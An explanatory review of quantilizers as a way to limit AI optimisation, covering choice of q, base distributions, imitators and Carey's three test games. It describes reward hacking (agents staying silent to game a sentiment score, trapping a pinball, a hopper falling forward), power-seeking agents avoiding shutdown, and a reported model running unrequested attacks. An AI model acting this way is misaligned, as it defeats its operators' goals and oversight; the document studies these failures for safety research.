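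Review has other limits that a larger sample doesn't remove. Reviewers can't count harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a loan that will default in three years, or harm they don't recognise. They may judge actions one at a time and miss damage that appears only when many people do the same thing. The samples may also not be independent. For example, 300,000 trades made by twenty people in one calm year contain much less information about crashes than 300,000 independent trades would.

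The review can itself be dangerous if someone has to carry out each action before its harm becomes visible. If the true probability is at the 3/n limit, n trials will produce three catastrophes on average. An operator can avoid this by using records of actions people have already taken, or by having experts judge proposed actions before anyone takes them. However, records can't include a disaster that would have destroyed the people keeping them.

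### Letting recorded losses set the limit

An operator can also fit the cap on the density ratio directly to recorded harm, without using k. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy, which serves as γ, and an untested optimised policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The user sets α, the highest average loss they will tolerate, and the safe policy must already meet this limit.

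1. Run the safe policy and record the loss from each action.
2. Choose a small cap, β. Wherever the optimised policy makes an action more than β times as likely as the safe policy does, cut its probability down to β times the safe one. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Estimate the loss under this clipped policy by giving more weight to recorded actions that it makes likelier. Add an allowance for the next, unseen action, as if it had the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
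4. Raise β step by step and stop before the estimate exceeds α.

Because of the rescaling, the actual limit on the density ratio is β divided by the total probability left after clipping. This limit corresponds to 1/q. The agent isn't strictly a quantilizer, since the optimised policy can have any shape, but the cap works in the same way.

Searching upwards from the cautious end avoids a selection bias. If the user instead estimated the risk of every candidate and took the boldest one that looked safe, they would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues prove that, with their procedure, the expected loss is at most α plus a term that grows with how much the chosen β would change if one record were different. This guarantee holds on average over situations and possible sets of records, not for a particular action in a particular situation. The user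 may have to recalibrate if the mix of situations changes.

This guarantee needs about a third as much data as the earlier figures from the rule of three, because it holds on average over data sets, while the rule of three gives 95% confidence. Suppose the records contain no losses, the worst loss is 1 and the density ratio can reach 10. By a rough calculation, the allowance for the unseen action falls to 1% after about 990 records. With a ratio of 1,000, it takes about 99,000.

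One of the experiments used a small language model to propose sequences for a synthetic task modelled on designing biological molecules, where some sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% of the total. The method kept their rate under control, and with tolerances above 0.6 it sometimes found slightly better sequences than the uncapped policy, probably because it wasted fewer trials. This is good evidence that operators can use recorded losses to set the cap in practice. But an infeasible sequence does little harm and testers can detect it at once, whereas a tolerance of 60% is far higher than anyone would accept for a catastrophe. The method can permit larger departures than k/q would because it measures where losses fall instead of assuming the worst case, but only for losses that somebody recorded.

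### Worst cases over a set of utility functions

So far the operator has described U's errors with a single average. A more general approach is to specify a set of utility functions that might be the true one, and to judge each way of acting by its lowest expected utility across the set. Mathematicians working on this approach call such a set an infrafunction. If the set contains every function that differs from U by at most k on average over γ, the best way of acting is a quantilizer.

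Unlike an ordinary utility function, an infrafunction can rank a mixture of actions above every action in it. Under an ordinary utility function, the expected utility of a mixture is the average of its actions' utilities, so some single action always does at least as well. An agent that has such a function but picks at random among inferior options would therefore gain by rewriting itself to stop. Under an infrafunction, a mixture can have a better worst case than any of its actions, as the quantilizer did against the adversary, and the agent then has no reason to remove its randomness.

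The agent keeps this stability only if, as it learns more, it updates the infrafunction in a way that depends on what it would have done if events had gone differently. Much of the stability also comes from the assumption about k. If a plan builds an unrestrained optimiser that does great harm, the plan must be very rare under γ, because otherwise the average error would exceed k. An operator who is wrong about k loses this protection too.

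The best agent changes if the operator limits the errors in a different way. If the limit applies to the root-mean-square error over γ (the square root of the average squared error), which gives more weight to large errors, the best agent still never takes actions that score below a threshold. Above the threshold, each action's density ratio is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. If the operator knows that no error exceeds some fixed amount, the best agent takes the highest-scoring action that γ can produce. With uniform scores and a limit of 0.02, the guarantee is 0.80 if the limit applies to the average error, 0.89 for the root-mean-square error and 0.98 for the largest error.

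The stronger guarantees require knowledge that an operator worried about rare disasters doesn't have. In the trading example, the average hidden cost is 0.945, but the root-mean-square cost is 15.9, nearly all of it from the crash. An operator who knew only the root-mean-square cost could guarantee no more than −10.3 and would leave the agent switched off. Knowing the average instead would allow a guarantee of 6.6. For harms of this kind, a limit on the average is more useful to know, and quantilizing is the right response to it.

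### Setting q by theory

Gillen proposes basing q on measurement instead of the operator's judgement. The agent starts with a learned probability distribution over utility functions, which might come from demonstrations that people have labelled with the value of their outcomes. The operator also needs a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases from the same source. Here the cases are policies drawn from γ, and the error is large when the learned distribution assigns a low probability to a policy's true utility.

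The 1/q limit on hidden cost also applies to this error, once a constant is added to make it non-negative. The agent discards any utility function that would break this limit, then chooses the distribution over policies with the best worst case among the remaining functions. A better model of human values leaves fewer functions, so the agent can optimise harder without anyone resetting q.

The simplest way to get the bound is to measure the error on labelled examples kept out of training and add a margin for sampling luck. Without such examples, the operator can use a bound from learning theory, but such bounds are loose. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 16%, where the estimated true error is 1.8%. With uniform scores, overestimating k by the same factor of about nine makes q about three times too large.

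The proposal gives the operator a principled way to find q, but people still supply the labels, so it can miss whatever reviewers miss. A commenter on the post pointed out that almost every way of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some worst case. Showing that a design is optimal in this sense therefore proves little without an argument that operators face that worst case. Gillen agreed, and thinks the worst case they face is an error that grows through selection.

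Another reader worried that operators would be tempted to keep lowering q, since each small reduction brings some gain and usually little extra harm. They may pass the point where the proxy fails and notice too late. Gillen replied that a q derived from theory should be slightly less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand. That seems a modest defence, since a competitor's better results would put operators under pressure to lower q however they had chosen it.

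### When to discard the top as well

An operator who knows only k shouldn't discard the highest-scoring actions in case the worst errors are among them, for example by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The hidden cost could be anywhere, and discarding the top lowers the average score while concentrating the agent on fewer actions. In the trading example, removing the crash from the 0.1-quantilizer lowers the guaranteed value from 3.90 to 2.93.

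But the true utility rises from 4.90 to 8.99, because the highest score in this example is the worst error. An operator who has reason to expect such an error can take it into account. In some of Gillen's toy examples, the best distribution isn't a quantilizer, because it drops the upper end where the estimate of utility is too noisy. A commenter argued that the best distribution should still be γ with some policies removed and the rest scaled up in proportion.

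An operator with a full model of the errors may not need randomness. Suppose U is exactly right for 99% of γ's actions, whose scores are uniform between 0 and 1. The other 1% are glitches, with scores uniform between 0 and 2 and an average true utility of 0.5 whatever they score. Every action that scores above 1 is a glitch, so the best choice is a single action that scores just below 1, which has an expected true utility of nearly 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.005 would sample only glitches and average a true utility of 0.5.

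A small mistake in the error model can undo this advantage. If the operator thinks genuine scores run up to 1.05 and picks an action that scores just below that, the action is certain to be a glitch and its expected true utility is 0.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 averages a true utility of 0.89, and its operator doesn't have to know where the glitches are.

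## Where the base distribution comes from and what it must contain

After settling how to choose q, an operator still needs a base distribution γ. The four main candidates are records of what people have done, a model trained to imitate those people, a general generative model such as a large language model, and a uniform distribution, which gives every action the same probability. Whichever the operator picks, good plans must be common enough under γ for the agent to reach them at the chosen q, and catastrophic plans must be much rarer than q.

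### How rare is rare enough

Suppose a task is so hard that only one in a million plans drawn from γ would accomplish it. Another one in ten million would score even higher but cause serious harm, and the rest would have little effect. The agent's chance of picking each kind of plan depends on q as follows.

| q | Harmful | Useful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
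| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With q at one in a million, the agent does harm 10% of the time. Raising q to one in 10,000 cuts the risk to 0.1%, but the agent then accomplishes the task only 1% of the time. Rerunning it until it succeeds doesn't help, because a harmful plan comes up before a useful one about 9% of the time. Useful plans are only ten times as common as harmful ones under γ, and no value of q can improve that ratio.

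To reduce the risk to 1% with q at one in a million, the operator needs at most one in 100 million plans in the base distribution γ to be harmful. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million reviewed samples with no harmful plans. For hard tasks, review alone can't establish that harmful plans are rare enough, so the operator needs some reason to expect this from how γ was produced.

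Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, argued in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) that for some targets, harmful plans are likely to be more common than good ones. His γ is a distribution over question-answering systems, and each system selected is used to set up the next round of selection. The target is a system whose values closely fit human feedback. For each such system, Demski expects many others with different but equally coherent values, and selecting one of those would be catastrophic. If one random system in a million has the intended values and ten in a million have other coherent values, q has to be about one in a million. The upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe is then ten in a million divided by q, or 1,000%, so it provides no guarantee of safety.

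The argument removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the agent will fail. The unwanted systems fit the feedback badly, so a good score would rank them below the intended one. But quantilizing was meant to protect the operator when the score is wrong. Demski didn't consider the problem fatal, though he thought it made the approach depend heavily on γ.

A reader suggested starting from a system that is already aligned and having γ propose only small changes to it. Good systems could then be rare among all possible systems, as long as few of the changes close to a good one are harmful. But "close" is hard to define. A small change to a neural network's weights might reverse its values, so the reader preferred to compare systems by their answers. Even then, a system could give almost all the same answers as the aligned one and differ only in recommending that its successor have the opposite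 values.

The operator can also make good plans more common by changing the agent's surroundings. If the task is to make one paperclip and the score stops rising at one, the operator can leave steel, equipment to melt it and a manipulator arm within reach. People can then see a safe way to do the job, and there are probably many similar ways, so a moderate q should be enough.

MIRI also mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization, which keeps the agent's impact low in one chosen domain without requiring it to be low overall. For example, a chess-playing agent might maximise over its moves while its network traffic stays within a factor of 1/q of what γ would produce. Good moves then needn't be common under γ, but the operator has to be right that any harm would come through the network.

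### A uniform distribution

A uniform γ needs no data, but its safety depends on what it is uniform over. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers policies that contain no information about their environment or the reward, such as a neural network with random initial weights. Because they lack this information, these policies typically perform poorly and are also unable to produce extremely bad outcomes.

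Random keystrokes are also harmless on average, but as with the coffee robot's random motor commands, q would have to be extremely small before the agent did anything useful. At that q, γ offers no protection against a harmful command, because it is exactly as likely as a useful one of the same length.

A γ that is uniform over outcomes makes it easy to get useful results, but also easy to get an agent that holds on to power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that, in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. The thesis extends this tendency beyond optimal agents to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, which can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters. Quantilizing over a uniform γ is retargetable because swapping the scores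 of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities.

A small example shows why q makes no difference. Suppose the agent can bring about ten outcomes and shuts down in only one of them. Take any ten different scores and consider every way of assigning them to the outcomes.

- At q = 0.1, the agent picks the top-scoring outcome, which is the shutdown in a tenth of the assignments.
- At q = 0.3, the shutdown is among the top three in three-tenths of the assignments, and the agent then picks it a third of the time, which again comes to a tenth.

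The same holds at every other q, including q = 1. If every assignment is equally likely, the agent stays running nine times out of ten whatever the operator does. With 99 such outcomes out of 100, it stays running 99 times out of 100.

The bound still holds here but is useless, because the agent stays running with 90% probability under γ, and the bound therefore allows a quantilizer to stay running with certainty at any q up to 0.9. Human behaviour is a better source for the base distribution because people don't treat all outcomes alike. If people in the agent's position resist being replaced 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 resists at most 10% of the time, however U ranks the outcomes.

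### Records of human actions

Records of human actions give the operator the most direct evidence that k is small, because people have already taken these actions and others have seen the results. The people needn't be trustworthy in every respect, as long as they avoid the particular outcomes that worry the operator. The operator can collect the records through the same interface that the agent will use, so that they reflect what the agent will be able to do.

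A base distribution built from records contains only plans that someone has already tried. With 10,000 recorded trades and q = 0.01, the agent picks from the best 100. If q is 0.0001 or less, it repeats the best recorded trade.

A recorded trade may also come from a different situation. Selling a large holding can be harmless in a busy market but cause a crash in a quiet one. The operator can restrict the records to similar situations, but this leaves fewer records, and possibly none for an unusual situation. A model trained on the records can fill the gaps by predicting what people would do in situations they haven't faced. The claim that k is small then depends on the model's predictions as well as on what people did.

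### General generative models

A language model trained on text from the internet covers far more situations than the records of one job. It also imitates many people the operator wouldn't choose as demonstrators, as well as fictional characters. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* pointed out that these models learn from a good deal of fiction, which can skew their predictions of what people would do.

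The operator has to prompt such a model to work on a task, and the prompt weakens the guarantee. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey suggested treating a language model as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the likelihood that a person would write the prompt. If one document in a billion opens with a certain prompt, conditioning on that prompt can make a document up to a billion times likelier than it is in general. The rarity of harm in ordinary text is therefore almost no evidence about text that follows an unusual prompt, and the operator has to estimate k again for the prompted model.

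Asking a generative model for more skill adds a different risk. Jermyn says in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that "actions taken by very capable agents" are a riskier class than ordinary human actions, and that some of those agents may be misaligned or deceptive. He also notes that this removes any formal guarantee about how much worse the actions can be than normal human ones. His general sense was that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment.

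A reply to Jermyn's post said that this was never the point, and that quantilizing over a generative model should be safer than using another kind of agent if the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. Those conditions rule out some AI agents as a source of γ. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the pre-release model completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs with its cyber classifiers off. If γ had that rate, the bound would give no guarantee for any q below 0.292.

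### What a learned imitator gets wrong

The bound holds for a learned γ as long as k describes the learned distribution. It can fail when the operator measures k on people and then applies it to a model of them, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to things people did. If a model moves 1% of its probability to something nobody would do, its average penalty rises by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If that action has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it every time.

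The operator could review samples from the model itself, but this wouldn't show how the model behaves in situations the review left out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator is least reliable in situations unlike any in its training data. They study an idealised Bayesian imitator, which keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about how a person behaves and averages their predictions. The weights favour hypotheses that a short computer program can express. In a new situation, the imitator has too little evidence to rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it gives them some probability, and an optimiser can then seek them out.

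Their proof builds a rogue hypothesis out of an ordinary one. Take any hypothesis about the person and add an instruction: once some event E has happened, act so as to get nearly the highest possible score. Until E happens, the two versions make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour either. The altered program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original and keeps that share until E occurs. Δ is made up of

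- the bits needed to describe the utility function;
- the bits needed to describe E;
- the bits needed for a number that combines the target score with the imitator's probability for the history so far;
- a constant for the search procedure.

The same reasoning applies to quantilizers. Near-maximising behaviour has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ relative to the imitator. A quantilizer scores at least as well as anything else within its cap, so once 1/q reaches 2^Δ, it must get a nearly maximal score, however well the person behaved. At q = 0.01, a single decision gives the agent only 6.6 bits of selection, far fewer than it takes to write down a search procedure. But the bits add up over many decisions, and the agent needs to switch to near-maximising behaviour only once.

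More training data barely helps. It affects the argument only by including more of the simplest events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

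No computer can run the idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. They also capped the agent's KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. KL divergence is an averaged measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A quantilizer with q at about one in 22,000 would stay within the 10-nat limit.

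The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because the student then often stayed silent too and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The agents used most of their allowed divergence from the base model on the first few empty turns, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation.

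GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the base model makes such silence too likely. Their estimate is a guess about the training data, and the failure was mild. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the highest-scoring plans tend to be simple, as the theory claims. But it is good evidence that an optimiser can find and amplify behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out.

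A commenter on the LessWrong post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial images, where tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier. They suggested checking the agent's behaviour at several scales, for example token by token and in summary. A strange conversation of plausible tokens would probably still have a strange summary.

### Plans that build a maximiser

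A plan to build a powerful optimiser is especially worrying, because it can score very highly and the new optimiser needn't follow any limit. MIRI's answer depends on such plans being rare under the base distribution γ.

The case for quantilizing requires U's average error over γ to be small. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* objected that such a γ is hard to find, because simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimisers from the rest. The commenter argued that there is therefore always a region at the top of the ranking where policies that create optimisers have most of the probability. If so, an operator who lowers q moves the agent further into that region.

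In the discussion that followed, participants had different kinds of γ in mind. Another participant meant an accurate distribution of what people do through a particular user interface. People aren't quantilizers, so a plan to rewrite oneself to stop being a quantilizer wouldn't appear in that γ, although a plan to build a successor might. The first commenter meant a much broader γ, which rules out some behaviour instead of admitting only familiar behaviour, because a narrow one would restrict the agent's abilities too much.

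MIRI's claim seems right for a γ that closely matches human behaviour, and the commenter's is plausible for one made up of simple policies. A learned imitator falls somewhere in between. It resembles people where it has plenty of data, but elsewhere its behaviour depends on which policies its training favours. By Cohen and colleagues' argument, these may include simple policies that pursue a high score.

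Human behaviour also changes. As people delegate more of their work to AI agents, a γ based on recent records will give delegation a higher probability than one based on older records.

As a remedy, the commenter proposed drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and policies. The agent would assume a lower worst-case utility for any plan that crossed a boundary. Simple boundaries take relatively few examples to learn and are harder for an optimiser to exploit. But if they apply to events in the world as well as to the agent's own policy, the agent has a reason to stop people from doing anything that would lead to an unfamiliar situation.

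### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, instead of averaging across its hypotheses. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose there are two equally plausible hypotheses about a trader.

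| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Averaging imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Keep the money in cash | 30% | 39% | 34.5% | 30% |
| Set off a crash | 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can set off a crash 50% of the time if it samples from the averaging imitator, but never does if it samples from the pessimistic one. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person does. An agent that keeps each action's probability within 1/q times the pessimistic imitator's therefore also keeps it within 1/q times the person's, so the operator can use a k measured on people. If the remaining actions have too little total probability to make up the agent's full distribution within that limit, the agent asks for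 help.

Earlier work by Cohen and others showed that the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking for help is finite. The probability must therefore fall towards zero, but it can fall slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this imitator because they had no practical way to compute it. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

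*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test of familiarity. The agent works out what a default algorithm would do, then finds the most similar stored situation paired with the same action. If the distance between that situation and the current one is small enough, the agent follows the default algorithm. Otherwise it asks for help. When the agent makes T decisions and each situation is described by n numbers, the paper sets the threshold distance at T^(−1/(n+1)). Over a million decisions, the threshold is 0.01 when n is 2 but about 0.32 when n is 11, so the agent treats much less similar situations as familiar when they take more numbers to describe.

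Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. Once it has seen consistently high rewards, it becomes averse to novel schemes because it has a lot to lose.

This caution limits what an agent can do. One reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if the operator can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first reader thought that rewards extrapolate further, since people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that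 their method could limit a superhuman system, and aim for performance that is "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic. A quantilizer is limited by how rare the necessary steps are under γ.

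## Which hidden errors the bound covers, in theory and in tests

The limit on expected harm depends on the hidden cost never being negative, but real scores also miss benefits. A trading agent that counts only money ignores both the damage from a crash and the benefit to a small company that gets funding. In his 2019 paper, Carey worked out how much of the theory still holds when the score can miss both benefits and harms, then tested quantilizers on three simple games.

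### Limits on the net error

In this framework an action's true utility is U + I, where I stands for everything the score omits. I is positive for a hidden benefit and negative for a hidden cost, so the hidden cost is c = −I. The operator doesn't know I, and assumes only that its average over γ is at least −k. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of their instructions, but must then demonstrate it. A driving instructor, for example, need not mention the mirrors if they check them when they drive.

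This assumption is weaker than the earlier one because it limits only the net error, so hidden benefits on some of γ's actions can offset hidden costs on others. The best strategy then depends on what else the operator knows about individual actions. In the table, b is the largest hidden benefit an action can have and w is the largest hidden cost. E[U] is the quantilizer's average proxy utility, and E_γ[U] is the imitator's.

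| What else the operator knows | Best strategy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| I is at most b | Quantilize | E[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| I is at least −w | Maximise or imitate | The larger of (highest U) − w and E_γ[U] − k |
| Nothing | Imitate | E_γ[U] − k |

### When hidden benefits have an upper limit

The first formula follows from the original proof. If I is never above b, then b − I is never negative, so the proof applies with b − I as the cost. This cost averages at most b + k under γ, and therefore at most (b + k)/q under the quantilizer. The average of I under the quantilizer is therefore at least b − (b + k)/q, which equals −k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

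With k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.2 if b is 0, but 9.2 if b is 1. The larger loss occurs when the 90% of γ that the quantilizer discards carries a hidden benefit of 1 and the 10% it keeps carries a hidden cost of 9.2. The average under γ is then 0.9 − 0.92 = −0.02, as the operator assumed, so the imitator loses 0.02 on average while the quantilizer loses 9.2.

No other strategy has a better guarantee in this case, but the best q can be much higher than before. The operator can find this q by using k + b in place of k in the earlier rule, and then add b to the resulting guarantee. The results below assume that scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and that k is 0.02.

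| b | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.48 or more | 1 | 0.48 |

In this example, once the hidden benefit b reaches 0.48, about half the whole range of scores, the operator should imitate rather than quantilize. Even when b is 0.3, quantilizing gains only 0.02 over imitation. In general, the operator should imitate when k + b is at least the gap between γ's average score and its lowest score.

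### When only the losses have a limit, or nothing does

Suppose instead that no action has a hidden cost above w, but hidden benefits can be any size. A maximiser then guarantees the highest score minus w. In the trading example, with w at 500, the maximiser guarantees −400, while the imitator guarantees 3.84. If w were 50, the maximiser would guarantee 50 and be the better choice.

A quantilizer does badly here because an adversary can hide benefits on the actions it discards. At q = 0.1, the adversary can put a hidden cost of 500 on each of the three actions the quantilizer might take. These actions have 15% of the probability in γ, so the costs lower γ's average by 75. A hidden benefit of about 87 on each of the other three actions brings the average back up to −0.945, which the operator's assumption allows. The quantilizer's average true utility is then 13.35 − 500, or −486.65. The adversary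 can do the same to any quantilizer that discards an action. Such a quantilizer risks losing w every time, as the maximiser does, and its average score can't be higher than the maximiser's.

Carey states the matching optimality result as Theorem 8, but the printed version is too strong. It says that for every strategy there are hidden effects that hold it to at most the imitator's guarantee and also at most the maximiser's. With w at 500, this would hold the imitator to −400, although the imitator is certain to average at least 3.84. The proof supports a weaker claim. It splits any strategy into a share λ of γ and a remainder, where λ is the lowest density ratio of any action, and constructs hidden effects under which the strategy's true utility is at most

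λ × (E_γ[U] − k) + (1 − λ) × (highest U − w).

A weighted average of two numbers can exceed the smaller but not the larger, so the correct result is that no strategy guarantees more than the larger of the two figures. The operator reaches that figure by imitating or maximising, whichever has the better guarantee.

If I has no limit in either direction, every strategy except imitation can lose any amount. An agent that departs from γ must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. The adversary puts a large cost on the first and an offsetting benefit on the second. For example, the trading agent with q = 0.5 buys shares after studying the accounts 50% of the time, compared with 25% under γ, and never keeps its money in cash, which γ does 30% of the time. A hidden cost of 1,000 on these share purchases and a hidden benefit of about 833 on cash cancel out under γ, but the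 agent loses 500 on average. If the agent departs less from γ, the adversary can cause the same loss by using a larger cost and benefit.

The original k/q limit still holds in all three cases if the average hidden cost over γ is at most k with every hidden benefit counted as zero. Any hidden benefits can then only raise the true utility. Kosoy's η, which excludes underestimates, limits the average cost in this way. In the example where the loss was 9.2, the average harm counted this way was 0.92, and dividing it by q gives 9.2. An operator who reviews samples from γ should therefore add up the harms without subtracting the benefits, because subtracting them may make k far too small.

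### Ordinary actions with large hidden effects

Taylor's 2015 post describes a case where counting harms separately from benefits would give an enormous k. Most ordinary actions might turn out either very well or very badly through butterfly effects. For example, a trade placed a second earlier might change who gets a job, and eventually who runs a government. Someone sampling from γ would not notice a problem, because the good and bad effects cancel on average. But a quantilizer might keep most of the expected harm and lose the benefits that balanced it.

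A simplified example shows when this would happen. Suppose half of all ordinary trades have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100. The imitator breaks even on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 does too if its ranking is unrelated to these hidden effects, because it then picks beneficial and harmful trades equally often. But if the harmful trades score even slightly higher, it picks a harmful one every time and loses 100. This loss equals the original bound, which is the average harm under γ (50) divided by q (0.5).

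The danger therefore depends on whether the agent can predict the effects. All of these quantities are averages over what might happen, so if nobody can tell a lucky trade from an unlucky one in advance, each trade has an expected hidden effect of about zero. Taylor had in mind a superintelligence that could find, among thousands of unremarkable trades, the few that would set off a chain of accidents ending in a large profit. γ offers little protection here, because the trades themselves are not unusual.

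According to MIRI, one limit that Taylor's paper establishes is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor left open how serious this problem is in practice. As one possible remedy, she suggested disrupting butterfly effects by having the agent reason as if some astronomically unlikely physical event were going to happen.

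In a forum post from 2019, Carey took the worry seriously enough to say that a fully general, autonomous task belongs in the unbounded case, where only imitation has a guarantee. He saw some consolation in that, since projects that imitate human reasoning would at least be safe in theory, though they could probably produce only a faster thinker and not a better one. For narrower tasks he thought the original assumption might be reasonable under four conditions:

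- doing somewhat better than the human demonstrator is enough;
- the human puts everything important into either the score or the demonstrations;
- the agent doesn't make very large unseen benefits less frequent;
- scores differ enough between actions to make departing from γ worthwhile.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because a benefit that nobody sees is also one that nobody will miss when it stops.

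The theory also assumes that the hidden errors are fixed, which may be wrong if γ consists of people who know how they are being judged. A reader of the forum post gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores, and suggested paying a fixed bonus to everyone above a cutoff. Good teachers who care about real learning could then pass without teaching to the test, although weak teachers would still teach to it. The reply said that quantilizing normally means picking at random from the teachers above a threshold, and that this works when the pool contains a limited amount of "counterfeit performance". If all the teachers exploit the test as far as they can, nothing limits that amount, and a k measured before they learned the rule would be out of date.

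### Three games with a faulty score

Carey built three environments by changing the reward in standard reinforcement learning tasks. In each one, the agent sees only a proxy reward, while the experimenter also measures a true reward. The theory's "actions" are whole policies here, and U and I are totals over an episode, which is one complete play of the game.

| Environment | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
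|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for each step until the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time survived plus distance moved |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, a known trick is to trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and nudge the table so that it bounces there indefinitely. The penalty for this is a weight λ times the proportion of time the ball spends there. Carey produced the Mountain Car data by playing the game himself. He and a student volunteer produced the Hopper data in about four hours, and the Pinball data came from an existing collection of human Atari games.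 The paper credits 1,462 Hopper trajectories to Carey and 2,273 to the volunteer. These add up to 3,735, which doesn't match the paper's total, so one of the three figures must be wrong.

The maximisers were reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy with standard algorithms: SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Pinball. All three exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

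The proxies for the first two games are sensible things to encourage, and forward lean was correlated with better performance in the human demonstrations. The trouble came from making them the entire reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 result by Ng and others that designers can add a certain kind of bonus without changing which policy is best. The bonus must equal the change in some measure of progress from one step to the next, adjusted for the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. If a designer added such a bonus for the car's position to the true reward, the car would gain reward by moving right and lose it by moving back. Carey's proxy instead rewards the car for every step it spends on the right, so the car can collect more by not finishing.

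To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network on them by behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to predict what the person did in each situation. The imitator was the same kind of network trained on all the demonstrations. Each quantilizer had five runs with different random seeds. The paper's text gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but its results chart lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The chart is probably right, because the main positive result is for q = 0.01.

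The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximisers in all three games. Against imitation they did worse:

- In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with a higher q did not improve on it much.
- In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

The abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximisers but not of imitation. Beating the maximisers was easier because Carey chose games in which maximising the proxy was likely to go wrong. The comparison with imitation shows whether selecting by U adds anything, since an operator who can quantilize can always imitate instead. Selecting by U did better than imitation in one of the three games, at one value of q.

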